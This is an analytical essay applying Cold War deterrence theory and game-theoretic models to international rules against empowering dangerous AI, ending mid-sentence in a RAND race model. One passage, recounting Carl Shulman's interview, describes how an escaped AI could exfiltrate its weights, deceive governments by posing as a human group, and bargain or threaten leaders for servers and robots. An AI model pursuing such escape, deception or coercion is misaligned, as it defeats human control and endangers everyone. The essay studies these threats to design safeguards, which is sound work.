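# Deterring actors with nothing left to lose, and what it means for rules against empowering dangerous AI

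## What a deterrent threat needs in order to work

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by making them expect to end up worse off if they commit it. Its theory comes mostly from the Cold War, when American strategists studied how nuclear weapons could be useful if nobody could safely fire them. The same theory applies to the newer problem of how to stop a government from empowering a dangerous AI, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe and that its users cannot rely on to obey. Empowering an AI can mean giving it computers, weapons, money or authority, or ceasing to supervise it.

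An international rule against empowering a dangerous AI would need to be enforced, and the obvious way is for other states to threaten to punish any government that breaks it. That threat may deter a secure and prosperous government, but it is much less clear that it would deter one that expects to be destroyed anyway.

### Punishment, denial and brute force

Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, drew the theory's basic distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens to hurt whoever commits the act, and deterrence by denial, which makes the act look unlikely to succeed. An alarm sign, an everyday example from Biddle (2020) in *Coercion Theory*, makes a burglar think about what the police will do to him, while a steel door makes him think about whether he can get in at all. NATO had the same two options against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. It could threaten nuclear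 retaliation or station enough troops on the border to make the invasion fail. Biddle points out that because the alliance had fewer ground forces than its opponent, even its denial relied on nuclear weapons.

Threatening to punish an attack and threatening to block it have different weaknesses. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, summarises Snyder's view that punishment threatens more damage, but the attacker has more reason to doubt it will come, because a punisher who fears being hit back may hesitate. A defending army does less damage but is far more certain to fight. Snyder admitted that the two methods overlap, since troops who block an invasion also kill invaders. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* (2023) addresses this overlap and proposes sorting threats by their means and by whether the response comes before or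 after the unwanted act. The timing matters a good deal for AI, because punishment arrives after the AI already has its servers or weapons, when the harm may be impossible to undo.

A more basic distinction is between coercion and brute force. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling defined coercion as the use of threatened pain to influence somebody's choice. Coercion needs the other side's cooperation, however grudging, whereas an army that uses brute force to occupy a province or blow up a depot only has to be stronger than whatever stands in its way. Schelling's example of prison can serve either purpose. A prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds by holding few. Schelling also noted that a driver can bluff his way through a junction against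 another driver but not against an unmanned vehicle, which has no driver to frighten.

Denial of capability, which means keeping the means of an act out of an actor's hands so that they cannot do it whatever their intentions, belongs on the brute-force side of that line. For AI, the means include compute (the specialised chips, and time on them, needed to train and run models) and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and lets whoever holds it run it). Refusing to sell a government chips is denial of capability, while persuading the same government that the AI would fail to save it is deterrence by denial. Unlike deterrence, denial of capability would still work on someone who had never heard of the measure. A burglar without tools fails even if he does not know why he could not buy them, but a steel door deters only a burglar who has seen it or expects it.

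The political scientist John Sawyer makes a related point in a volume that Richard Marsh reviews in *Deterrence by Denial* (Strategic Studies Quarterly). Punishment works through a conditional threat to retaliate if the adversary acts. A strong defence needs no such threat because it changes how a would-be attacker sees the existing situation. Sawyer prefers to call this effect dissuasion, though the older term, deterrence, has stuck. His point explains why a defence can work without anyone having the nerve to carry out a threat.

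Timing also separates threats that prevent an act from threats that reverse one. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone do something, including stop what they are already doing. Compellence is harder than deterrence because the threatener usually has to move first and set a deadline, and the target has to give way in public. Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies by Alexander Downes, who put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent. A government that has not yet let a dangerous AI into its data centres can comply with a threat by continuing to keep it out. Once the AI is running there, other states must make that government switch off something it has come to depend on.

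### The conditions for a working threat

A threat of punishment needs five things to work. The threatener must be able to detect the act, have the power to hurt the actor, and have the will to use it. The actor must expect obedience to leave them clearly better off than punishment would. The actor must also know all this, which requires hearing and understanding the threat.

Arms-control negotiators have tended to put most of their effort into detection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of being caught does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. In an article a year later, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, he added that even with excellent inspectors, a state will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Iklé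 saw that a merely restorative response, in which the injured states rebuild the weapons they had given up, does little to deter, because it puts the cheater back where he would have been without the treaty and so he has risked nothing by trying. A deterrent response has to leave him worse off than that, and the injured states have to bear the burden of imposing it.

A deterrent threat also depends on the target believing that the threatener is willing to carry it out. Schelling observed that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A threat to fight for something far away is harder to make believable, especially when the target cares more about the outcome than the threatener does. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), a planning document for American commanders, describes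 an adversary fighting for his regime's survival against a United States with much less at stake, and warns that he may not believe the threat. States enforcing a rule on AI would face that imbalance constantly, because they would have to be ready to risk a war over a data centre against a government for which it might be the last hope.

The fourth condition is the one that may fail with desperate actors. Schelling wrote that "suffering requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose". He also insisted that a threat comes with an assurance that the harm will not follow if the victim obeys. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he believes that standing still will keep him from being shot. Schelling gave an example from his own family: he would warn one child that bad behaviour might make him angry, and another would weaken the warning by saying that Daddy was mad already.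 Without that assurance, a threat may also backfire. In discussing surprise attack, Schelling pointed out that an enemy who thinks you are about to strike him whatever he does has more reason to strike first, and quickly.

Two terms make the fourth condition precise. An actor's baseline is what they expect to happen to them if they obey the rule. Their floor is the worst outcome they can suffer, in their own judgment. A threat can take away at most the difference between the two. Suppose a ruler scores his possible futures from 0 (his own death and the end of his regime) to 100. A secure ruler might put his baseline at 80, so his enemies can threaten to take up to 80 points from him. A ruler who expects rebels to take the capital and hang him within the month might put it at 3, and his enemies can't threaten to take more than those 3 points, however many missiles they add. How much this limit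 matters also depends on how good a chance the forbidden act offers him.

What an actor has left to lose depends on what that actor values. A ruler who cares only about his own survival has nothing left to lose once he falls from power, even if his country could still suffer far more. Biddle draws on the political scientist Robert Pape's work on bombing campaigns, which found that leaders attached to a cause are often willing to let their populations suffer if the regime survives. Even an enormous threat to such a ruler's cities may endanger little that he values. Conversely, a defeated general who wants his family to live, or his nation to outlast him, has more to lose than the state of his army suggests.

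American doctrine calls what an adversary expects to happen if he doesn't act the "consequences of restraint", and gives it equal standing with the benefits and costs of acting. According to US Strategic Command, deterrence can fail even when an adversary expects to lose more than he gains by attacking, if he thinks he will lose even more by holding back. Its example is Japan before the Second World War. Many senior Japanese officers knew that a long war with the United States would probably end in defeat, but Japan's leaders thought it would be worse to lose the country's international standing for lack of raw materials. Simple accounts of deterrence leave this out. For instance, the inequality that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George compares the risks of attacking with the gains, but has no term for what happens to an adversary who doesn't attack. The 2022 US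 National Defense Strategy, which Cabayan (2023) quotes, includes it in the phrase "net benefits of aggression relative to restraint".

A state can also deliberately raise the baseline, meaning the outcome its opponent expects if he holds back. In 1991 the United States wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the coalition that was driving his army out of Kuwait. President Bush wrote to him hinting at a terrible response, and American forces deployed defences against his missiles. Washington also made clear that the war would stop at the liberation of Kuwait. US Strategic Command counts this as a separate contribution to deterrence, because it gave Saddam a tolerable future if he held back. Saddam did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it. As Biddle says of deterrence in general, when someone refrains from an act,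 outsiders cannot know why, or whether he ever meant to do it.

A threat can stop working on an actor for two reasons, and the remedies differ. Biddle writes that coercion fails if the target will suffer either way, or "if it has already suffered all it can". In the first case, the threatener causes the problem. A government that expects the same invasion whether or not it obeys has no reason to obey, however much it still has to lose. A believable promise not to invade if it obeys would restore the choice. In the second case, the ruin may come from elsewhere, such as a neighbour's army or a revolution at home, and the threatener's promise to hold its fire would not prevent it. Someone would have to improve the actor's prospects, which the states that back the rule may not want to do. US Strategic Command concedes that American aims will sometimes be incompatible with offering an adversary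 any acceptable future. Deterrence may then play little or no part in the strategy.

### A losing government and an AI that might save it

Such a government might be losing a war, or be so far behind in a technological race that it expects to be at its rivals' mercy in a few years. If a dangerous AI is within its reach, using it might give the government the advantage, but the government knows that the AI might also escape all control.

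The AI could come from outside the government's own laboratories. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed how AI systems that had escaped their developers' control might gain power in the physical world. He thought some would bargain for it. An AI that had taken over its own servers could copy its weights out and approach the leaders of countries "on the outs with the world system", such as North Korea, or of great powers such as China and Russia. It would ask for server farms under its own control and workers to build robots for it. In return, it would offer the technology to catch up with the leading powers.

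Neither side would have much reason to trust the other. Shulman suggested that the AI could hand over some things whose value the government could check at once. It could add that if this government refused, the leaders in the race would keep pulling ahead, or another country would take the deal. In the terms above, the AI would be telling the government how poor its baseline is. Earlier in the conversation, Shulman had argued that a laggard might agree because AI could expand industry and armed force so quickly that a major power left out of the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it.

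Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to think that helping an AI build robot armies was a sound strategy, and he hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a Faustian bargain. But he acknowledged that the AI might pose as a human group, perhaps a crime syndicate, that wanted a server farm and could not rent one. Such deception would defeat a threat in a different way, because a government cannot know that the threat applies to it if it does not know it is dealing with an AI.

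Shulman replied that the AI could argue that it bore humanity no ill will, that treating its partners well afterwards would take it little effort, and, again, that others might accept. It could also threaten the country or the leader himself, who might come to believe that he would die that day unless he cooperated. Such threats make the rule-maker's position worse than ordinary desperation does, because the AI itself can make the outcome of keeping the rule worse for the leader, who is then threatened whether he breaks the rule or keeps it.

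Shulman cited the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. Most of the forces that brought down the Aztec empire were local people who resented its rule and allied themselves with a small band of well-armed Spaniards, who later subjugated them too. The parallel supports the idea that a group with a bad enough baseline will side with a dangerous outsider. It is weaker as an answer to Patel, who argued that governments would see the danger coming. The Spaniards' allies had no comparable warning that their partners would turn on them, while a government that knows it is dealing with a runaway AI has heard such warnings for years.

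Threatening the AI itself does not solve this problem. Shulman doubted that mutual destruction would do much to restrain a rogue AI, since it might not care about losing particular copies of itself so long as some survived with the means to rebuild. Such an AI would resemble Schelling's unmanned vehicle. Any threat behind the rule therefore has to deter people, especially the leaders who decide whether to let the AI in.

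The claim to test is that threats fail against a government in this position, and that a rule against empowering dangerous AI must therefore rest on denying it the capability. The claim that threats fail assumes that the government really is close to the worst outcome it could face, that nobody can or will improve its prospects, and that its own fear of the AI does not hold it back. It also assumes that deterrence by denial works no better than punishment, on the grounds that a leader facing certain ruin may take a gamble he expects to lose. Even if all of these assumptions are true, the rule can work only if other states can actually withhold chips, weights and access. If they cannot, threats will not deter a desperate government, and it will have the AI as well.

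## Calculating how much a threat can do against a given actor

Whether a threat works on a particular government depends on how well off it expects to be if it obeys, how likely it thinks the AI is to save it, and how likely other states are to punish it if the AI does not. Simple algebra can combine these into a test of whether a threat will work. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, sets out threats in a table where the victim can comply or resist and the threatener can accept or punish. For a desperate government, the table also needs the chance that resisting succeeds.

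### The point at which a threat stops working

We can score a ruler's outcomes from 0, his floor, to 1, the best outcome he can hope for. His baseline, b, lies in between. The secure ruler in the earlier example, with 80 points out of 100, has b = 0.8, and the ruler who expects rebels to hang him within the month has b = 0.03.

Suppose the ruler breaks the rule and hands his data centres to a dangerous AI. With probability p the AI delivers the best outcome, and he is then too strong for anyone to punish. With probability 1 − p it fails him. Other states punish a failed attempt all the way down to the floor with probability q. If they don't, he is back at b, no worse off than before he tried. On average, breaking the rule is worth

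p × 1 + (1 − p) × [q × 0 + (1 − q) × b] = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)b

Obeying is worth b. He obeys only if b is the larger of the two, and moving the terms in b to the left gives

b × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] > p

The square bracket multiplies out to p + q − pq, so the condition for obedience is

b > p / (p + q − pq)

The denominator is the chance that the attempt moves the ruler away from b, up or down, and the fraction is the share of those moves that are up. A ruler with a high baseline will gamble only if most of those moves are up, but a very small share is enough for one with a low baseline.

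If punishment is certain (q = 1), the denominator is 1 and the condition becomes b > p. A ruler at 0.8 then needs an 80 percent chance of rescue to break the rule, while a ruler at 0.05 needs only 5 percent. Deterrence weakens as punishment becomes less certain. If an AI has a 5 percent chance of saving the ruler, certain punishment deters every ruler whose baseline is above 0.05. With an even chance of punishment, the baseline has to be above about 0.10. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to be above 0.34, so even a ruler a third of the way up from ruin would break the rule for a 5 percent chance of rescue.

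Turned round, the same formula gives the chance of rescue that is just enough to make each ruler break the rule:

| Baseline b | Punishment certain | Punishment at even odds | Punishment one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The formula also gives the chance of punishment that other states need to make believable. When the chance of rescue is 5 percent, a ruler at 0.8 obeys if he sees little more than a 1 percent risk of punishment, while a ruler at 0.1 has to see a 47 percent risk. For a ruler at 0.03, the required risk is 170 percent, which is impossible. Cold War strategists worried above all about making threats believable. The formula suggests that this effort helps mainly with actors in the middle of the range, because a secure ruler needs very little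 convincing and a ruined one would not obey even if he were certain of punishment.

The condition doesn't include the size of the punishment because the calculation already assumes the worst possible one. A punishment that leaves the actor above the floor deters less. Suppose sanctions would lower a ruler from his baseline of 0.05 to 0.04. Even if the sanctions are certain, he will break the rule for any chance of rescue above about 1 percent.

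A threat cannot deter an actor if the punishment would leave him no worse off than obeying. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat "capable" only if the threatened player prefers the existing situation to what happens when the threat is carried out, and shows that deterrence always fails without this. His example is a game with up to three moves. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to concede or resist, and a challenger who meets resistance decides whether to back down or fight. In one version, the challenger would rather fight than accept the existing situation, and the defender would rather fight than concede, so the defender's threat is fully credible. Reasoning back from the last move shows that the challenger would fight if resisted and that the defender would resist. The challenger makes its demand anyway because it prefers the war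 it expects to the existing situation, so deterrence fails without either side bluffing or miscalculating.

Zagare also finds an upper limit, past which making war more damaging adds nothing to deterrence. A punisher who would suffer too much from carrying out a threat, he argues, prefers to give way, and the other side knows it. A rule-maker who tries to deter a desperate government with ever heavier threats can run into both limits, because the government has no more to lose and the threat itself becomes harder to believe.

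### Whose numbers these are

All three numbers are the ruler's own estimates. Ellsberg concluded that because payoffs and risks are subjective, successful blackmail is an art that logic alone cannot settle. But the baseline b has an exact definition. It is the lowest chance of rescue at which the ruler would stake everything he has, knowing that failure means ruin. When punishment is certain, the condition b > p only restates that definition, so the hard part of applying it is estimating b. The baseline already includes the ruler's attitude to risk, so two rulers in the same military position can have different baselines if one is more willing to gamble.

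Outsiders can only guess at an actor's baseline, b, and a good model should include that uncertainty. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao 2019) assumes that an aggressor attacks if the benefit of winning times the chance of winning, minus the cost of fighting, exceeds the value he places on the existing situation. The defender doesn't know that value, only how likely each possible value is, so the model gives a probability that deterrence works. The same approach works here. Suppose a rule-maker thinks that a government's baseline is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and that the AI has a 5 percent chance of saving it. If punishment is certain, there is a 75 percent chance that the government obeys. That chance falls to about 52 percent if punishment is 50 percent likely, and to zero if punishment is 10 percent likely.

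Nakao's model assumes that an aggressor always has more to lose. The aggressor's losses rise in step with the defender's spending on punishment, without limit, so a rich enough defender can always deter. That guarantee doesn't hold for desperate actors, because there is a limit to how much worse off punishment can make them.

Errors in estimating b matter most near the threshold. If the chance of rescue is 5 percent and punishment is certain, a government with b = 0.06 obeys and one with b = 0.04 does not, and no intelligence service could reliably tell them apart. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) reports a similar result in models built on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of by their total value. In those models, a very small change in how a challenger values the existing situation can change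 whether it threatens.

As AI systems become more capable, a government may also see a greater chance that one of them could rescue it. A threat that deterred the government last year can then fail, even though its position is no worse and the threat is no weaker.

### Making the attempt look hopeless

Deterrence by denial works on p. Other states try to convince the ruler that the AI will not save him, perhaps by showing that they could destroy its data centres before it had built anything useful. Solving the same condition for p shows how low his hopes have to fall before he obeys:

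p < bq / (1 − b + bq)

For any baseline b above zero, some positive chance of rescue is small enough to satisfy this condition, so denial can in principle deter anyone who still has something to lose. But the right-hand side falls to 0 as b does, and it equals b when punishment is certain. In that case, a ruler with b = 0.05 is deterred only if he believes the AI has less than a 5 percent chance of saving him, and a ruler with b = 0.001 only if he believes it has less than one chance in a thousand. At b = 0 the condition becomes p < 0, which is impossible, so he makes the attempt however hopeless it looks.

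Punishment and denial both fail when b reaches zero. By trying, the ruler risks at most b for a chance p of the best outcome. Punishment can make the loss more certain and denial can lower p, but when b is zero he has nothing to lose, so any chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

The difficulty begins well before the figure reaches zero. There is no track record for judging whether an untested AI has a one in a hundred or a one in a thousand chance of rescuing a government. States trying to deter the ruler would have to persuade him of the lower figure, while a runaway AI of the kind Shulman described would argue for a higher one.

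The result changes if the attempt itself uses up something the actor values. A ruler's only remaining asset might be an airfield from which his family can still escape, and he might have to pull his last loyal troops away from it to guard the AI's servers. He would then lose the airfield by trying, whether or not anyone punished him. That loss acts like a punishment with q = 1, so he obeys if the airfield is worth more to him than p. Strictly speaking, his baseline was above the floor all along, because he still had the airfield. In practice, it is easier to deter a desperate government from using an AI that needs much of its remaining electricity, money or soldiers than from using one it can simply switch on.

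Denial fails even with secure rulers if trying brings no punishment or other loss. If q is 0, the threshold p/(p + q − pq) becomes p/p, or 1, and only a ruler who already has the best possible outcome obeys. Any other ruler can try, and if the attempt fails, they are back where they started. Iklé found the same flaw in responses that only restore the previous balance after a country cheats on arms control.

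Denial, which means preparing to block an attack, is still useful when it fails to deter. According to Nakao, it makes an attack less likely to be launched and less likely to succeed if it is. Punishment has only the first effect. A ruler who cannot be frightened will go ahead in either case, but good defences make him more likely to fail. This advantage is limited in the AI case, since an AI that fails to save its patron may still escape or do harm.

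Blocking also takes strength. In Nakao's model, a small defending force hardly changes the outcome of a war, so a weak defender does best to put all its resources into being able to punish an attacker. The example is North Korea, which has neglected its conventional army for its nuclear programme. States too weak to stop a desperate neighbour's AI programme could only threaten punishment, which would not deter a neighbour with nothing left to lose.

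When b = 0, only denial of capability still works, because it does not depend on the ruler's choice. Whether states can keep chips, weights and access from a government is a practical question for later. Under the formula, a partial embargo is much weaker than a complete one because it leaves the government a choice. If a government gets a tenth of the chips it wanted, its chance of rescue may fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, but it will still make the attempt if its baseline is below 1 percent.

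### A pause agreement between two countries

The formula takes as given the chance that a violation succeeds. In an agreement to stop AI development, that chance depends on how well the parties monitor each other and how much they are willing to pay for it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when such an agreement can hold, using a model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

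Either country can keep to the pause or secretly advance. In Gan's main example the payoffs are the same for both:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and its rival does not respond in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

Gan derives these figures by valuing a country's survival at 1 and strategic control of the future at a further 4, which the countries split evenly if both pause or both race. He puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do, and subtracts 0.8 for racing and 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get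 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring changes the sums. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both fall back to the contested race. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the country that has been waiting and continuing to wait only 0.6. A country that cheats therefore gets R if the inspectors catch it and T if they don't. It complies if C is worth at least as much as this gamble, which requires a chance of detection of at least

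1 − (C − R)/(T − R) = 1 − 1.5/2.2 ≈ 32%

A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a fairly modest risk of discovery is enough to deter it. A breakout at this level of monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time, but the agreement holds because neither country thinks those odds are worth taking.

This is the earlier threshold with different labels. If the contested race has a value of 0 and a successful breakout has a value of 1, cooperation has a value of 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. Every failed breakout brings the penalty, so q = 1, and the condition b > p requires a breakout to have less than a 68 percent chance of success.

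Gan's example assumes two countries that both benefit from the pause. Suppose instead that one is losing a war for other reasons, so a pause freezes it in a bad position. The table below shows the results of lowering that country's value of C in Gan's formulas and leaving everything else unchanged. The first row is Gan's example, at the start of the pause. The last two columns are in the same units as the payoffs.

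| Value of cooperating (C) | Detection chance needed | Monitoring bill for each country | Most the desperate country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 32% | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 95% | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.01 | over 99% | 12.1 | 0.01 |

A country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, C − R, so the country that most needs monitoring will pay the least for it. In the second row, the rival has no reason to cover that country's share. Monitoring applies to both countries and costs each the same, and the rival's own share of 3.3 already exceeds the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In this example, the agreement fails long before either country is desperate, because it becomes too expensive once C falls below about 2.26, roughly a tenth less than Gan's starting value.

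As C approaches R, the fraction (C − R)/(T − R) approaches zero, and the required chance of detection rises to 100 percent. This is true for any payoffs with T above C and C above R, and the particular values affect only how fast the requirement rises.

A country at 1.1 in this game has almost nothing to lose from a return to the race, the only penalty in the model, but it isn't necessarily ruined in the fuller sense. If other states could credibly add sanctions or an attack that left a cheat with 0 instead of 1.0, the detection chance needed at C = 1.1 would fall from 95 percent to 66 percent. Such threats work only while the country can still be made worse off. They also make cheating less attractive without making the agreement more attractive, so they wouldn't increase what the country would give up for monitoring.

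Gan tests a milder form of inequality, in which the leader would win more than half of the control in a contested race. The follower then gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, as the country with less to gain is in the cruder calculation above. If the leader would win 55 percent, the agreement fails at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60 percent, it fails at month 2.9.

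Other models use the same baseline under different names. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of cooperating at 1 and of catastrophe at 0, and expresses the value of winning the AI race as a multiple of the value of cooperating. A country that values winning at 2 has a baseline of 0.5 on the earlier scale, while a desperate country with a baseline of 0.05 would value winning at 20. The same model suggests that if other states detect a violation quickly, the first country to defect may have a chance of winning close to 0.5. That could deter a country that values the existing balance highly, but a country at 0.05 needs only a tenth of that chance to justify defecting.

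The key figure in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing. Lowering it makes a stable pause possible, because it leaves the loser with something. The model also includes a situation called Subversion, in which the leading state prefers to pause but the state behind sees a small opening and races. The model separately addresses how far fear of the AI itself would stop the second state.

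### The shrinking response window

Detecting a secret violation is useful only if other states still have time to respond. This response window runs from the start of the violation to the point at which they can no longer answer it. Gan ties the window to the follower's catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the paused leader by advancing in secret. The catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, although the follower is only six months behind, because most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and that source runs out as the gap closes.

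Gan's window shrinks because both countries keep accumulating compute while they comply with the pause. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme launched later starts from the same level of AI but with more compute, so it catches up with the leader sooner. The window falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of full compliance and to 5.7 after two. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout, so nothing visible changes.

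With less time to catch a cheat, inspectors have to search harder to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent, which costs more. At month 18, the agreement is worth 1.04 to each country after monitoring costs, just above the 1.0 each would get from racing. Its value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, when the window for catching a cheat is down to 6.89 months. At month 24, the agreement is worth 0.70, and both countries would refuse to continue.

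A fixed deadline for detecting cheating can therefore become too slow while the agreement is still in force. The post *AI breakout time* proposes modelling an AI pause on the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a nuclear bomb. By Gan's figures, controls that left a one-year margin at the start would have to tighten steadily to preserve it. A follower that began cheating at month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who discovered the cheating after ten months would meet a one-year standard but still be too late.

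Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9. Compute that doubles every three months has the same effect. Committing both countries to the same safety research, and checking that they do it, extends the agreement to month 25.5 by making the pause safer and so more valuable. Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

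The worse the follower's baseline, the longer the window the agreement requires, so a shrinking window breaks it sooner. If cooperation is worth 2.3 to the follower instead of 2.5, the agreement requires a window of at least 10.9 months, and the window falls below that within the first half-year. If cooperation is worth 1.5, the window would have to be 80 months.

Gan chose many of the inputs behind these dates for illustration. He says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he also assumes the catastrophe risks in the payoffs, the even split of control, and the costs of racing, pausing and monitoring. The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes a 12-month window for the follower to respond. He takes the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the rate of compute growth. The model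 itself implies that the window shrinks if compute keeps growing and neither side's AI improves.

He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, at month 39.6. If winning depends on reaching that stage first, overtaking the leader would not be enough. But a government losing a war might want only a few months with the better AI.

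The dates depend most on how dangerous AI development is. The payoffs are based on milder risks than the rest of Gan's scenario, in which two countries racing at full speed face an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the game uses that 80 percent figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only at month 6.1, after safety research has made racing less dangerous, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. In a version where racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts about three days.

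## Checking whether the danger of the AI itself restrains anyone

The danger of an AI restrains a government from empowering it only if holding back makes that government safer, which may not be true in a race between two governments. Where it is true, a rule against empowering a dangerous AI might need no penalty. If the AI escapes control and kills everyone, the government that empowered it dies too, even if other states never detect the violation or are unwilling to respond.

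### How the risk of ruin drops out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. The state that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend. It then yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the AI is misaligned, and the resulting ruin costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

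Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading is worth more to it than following. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. That leaves (1 − 2S)πV > I, or

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.2. A state then deploys once V passes 5, whether D is 100 or 1,000. Yet deployment is worth its risk, in the sense that the leader expects to come out ahead, only if V is above 405 in the first case and 4,005 in the second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A larger D widens it by raising the upper threshold while the lower one stays at 5. With a prize of 10, for example, the payoffs are:

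| What happens (V = 10) | Payoff if D = 100 | Payoff if D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The state deploys first | −79 | −799 |
| Its rival deploys first | −80 | −800 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Each state scores one point more by going first than by going second in both columns, so both race, though they would be far better off if neither did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan compares this to building a product that has a 50 percent chance of exploding. No company would build it for an ordinary market, but states might if the winner got the whole world and the loser would be caught in the explosion anyway.

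In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike survives, since its rival fears retaliation too. Waiting is therefore worth about 0, with no ruin term to cancel the one in the attacker's payoff. The threshold for a first strike becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before the enemy can use it. The prospect of a worse war therefore does deter a first strike. With the same numbers, the prize has to exceed 405 if D is 100 and 4,005 if D is 1,000.

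The nuclear standoff and Tan's race differ in the baseline, which is a state's chance of surviving if it holds back. An AI that kills its user is a certain punishment, so it should deter anyone whose baseline is higher than their chance of success. In the nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives. In Tan's race, a state that obeys the rule still faces ruin four times in five, because its rival's AI is just as likely to be misaligned, so the race itself has made both states desperate.

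The ruin term would cancel even if one state feared ruin more than the other, since each compares only its own two payoffs. But it cancels exactly only when both AIs are equally likely to be aligned. If a state trusts its own AI more than its rival's, going first gains it an extra D × (π of its own AI − π of the rival's), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 1,000 and a state gives its own AI a 21 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's 20 percent, the premium is 10. That is ten times the cost of deploying, so the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. He also concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise everyone's estimate of D, which either cancels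 or gives states that trust their own AI more a stronger reason to go first.

The same term can also restrain a state, a case Tan does not pursue. Suppose a government has rushed its work and thinks its own AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, while its rival's has a 20 percent chance. It then deploys first only if the prize is above 110 when D is 100, or above 1,010 when D is 1,000. A government in trouble is likely to have less time and fewer safety researchers than its rival, so such cases could be common. But the term would restrain the government only if it admitted that its own AI was the more dangerous one.

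### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Tan's result assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not, and that second place is worth almost nothing. The first assumption separates his model from the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND. In the RAND model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a careful pace and going faster but less safely. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

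With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 5, numbers chosen here for illustration, a country's expected payoffs are:

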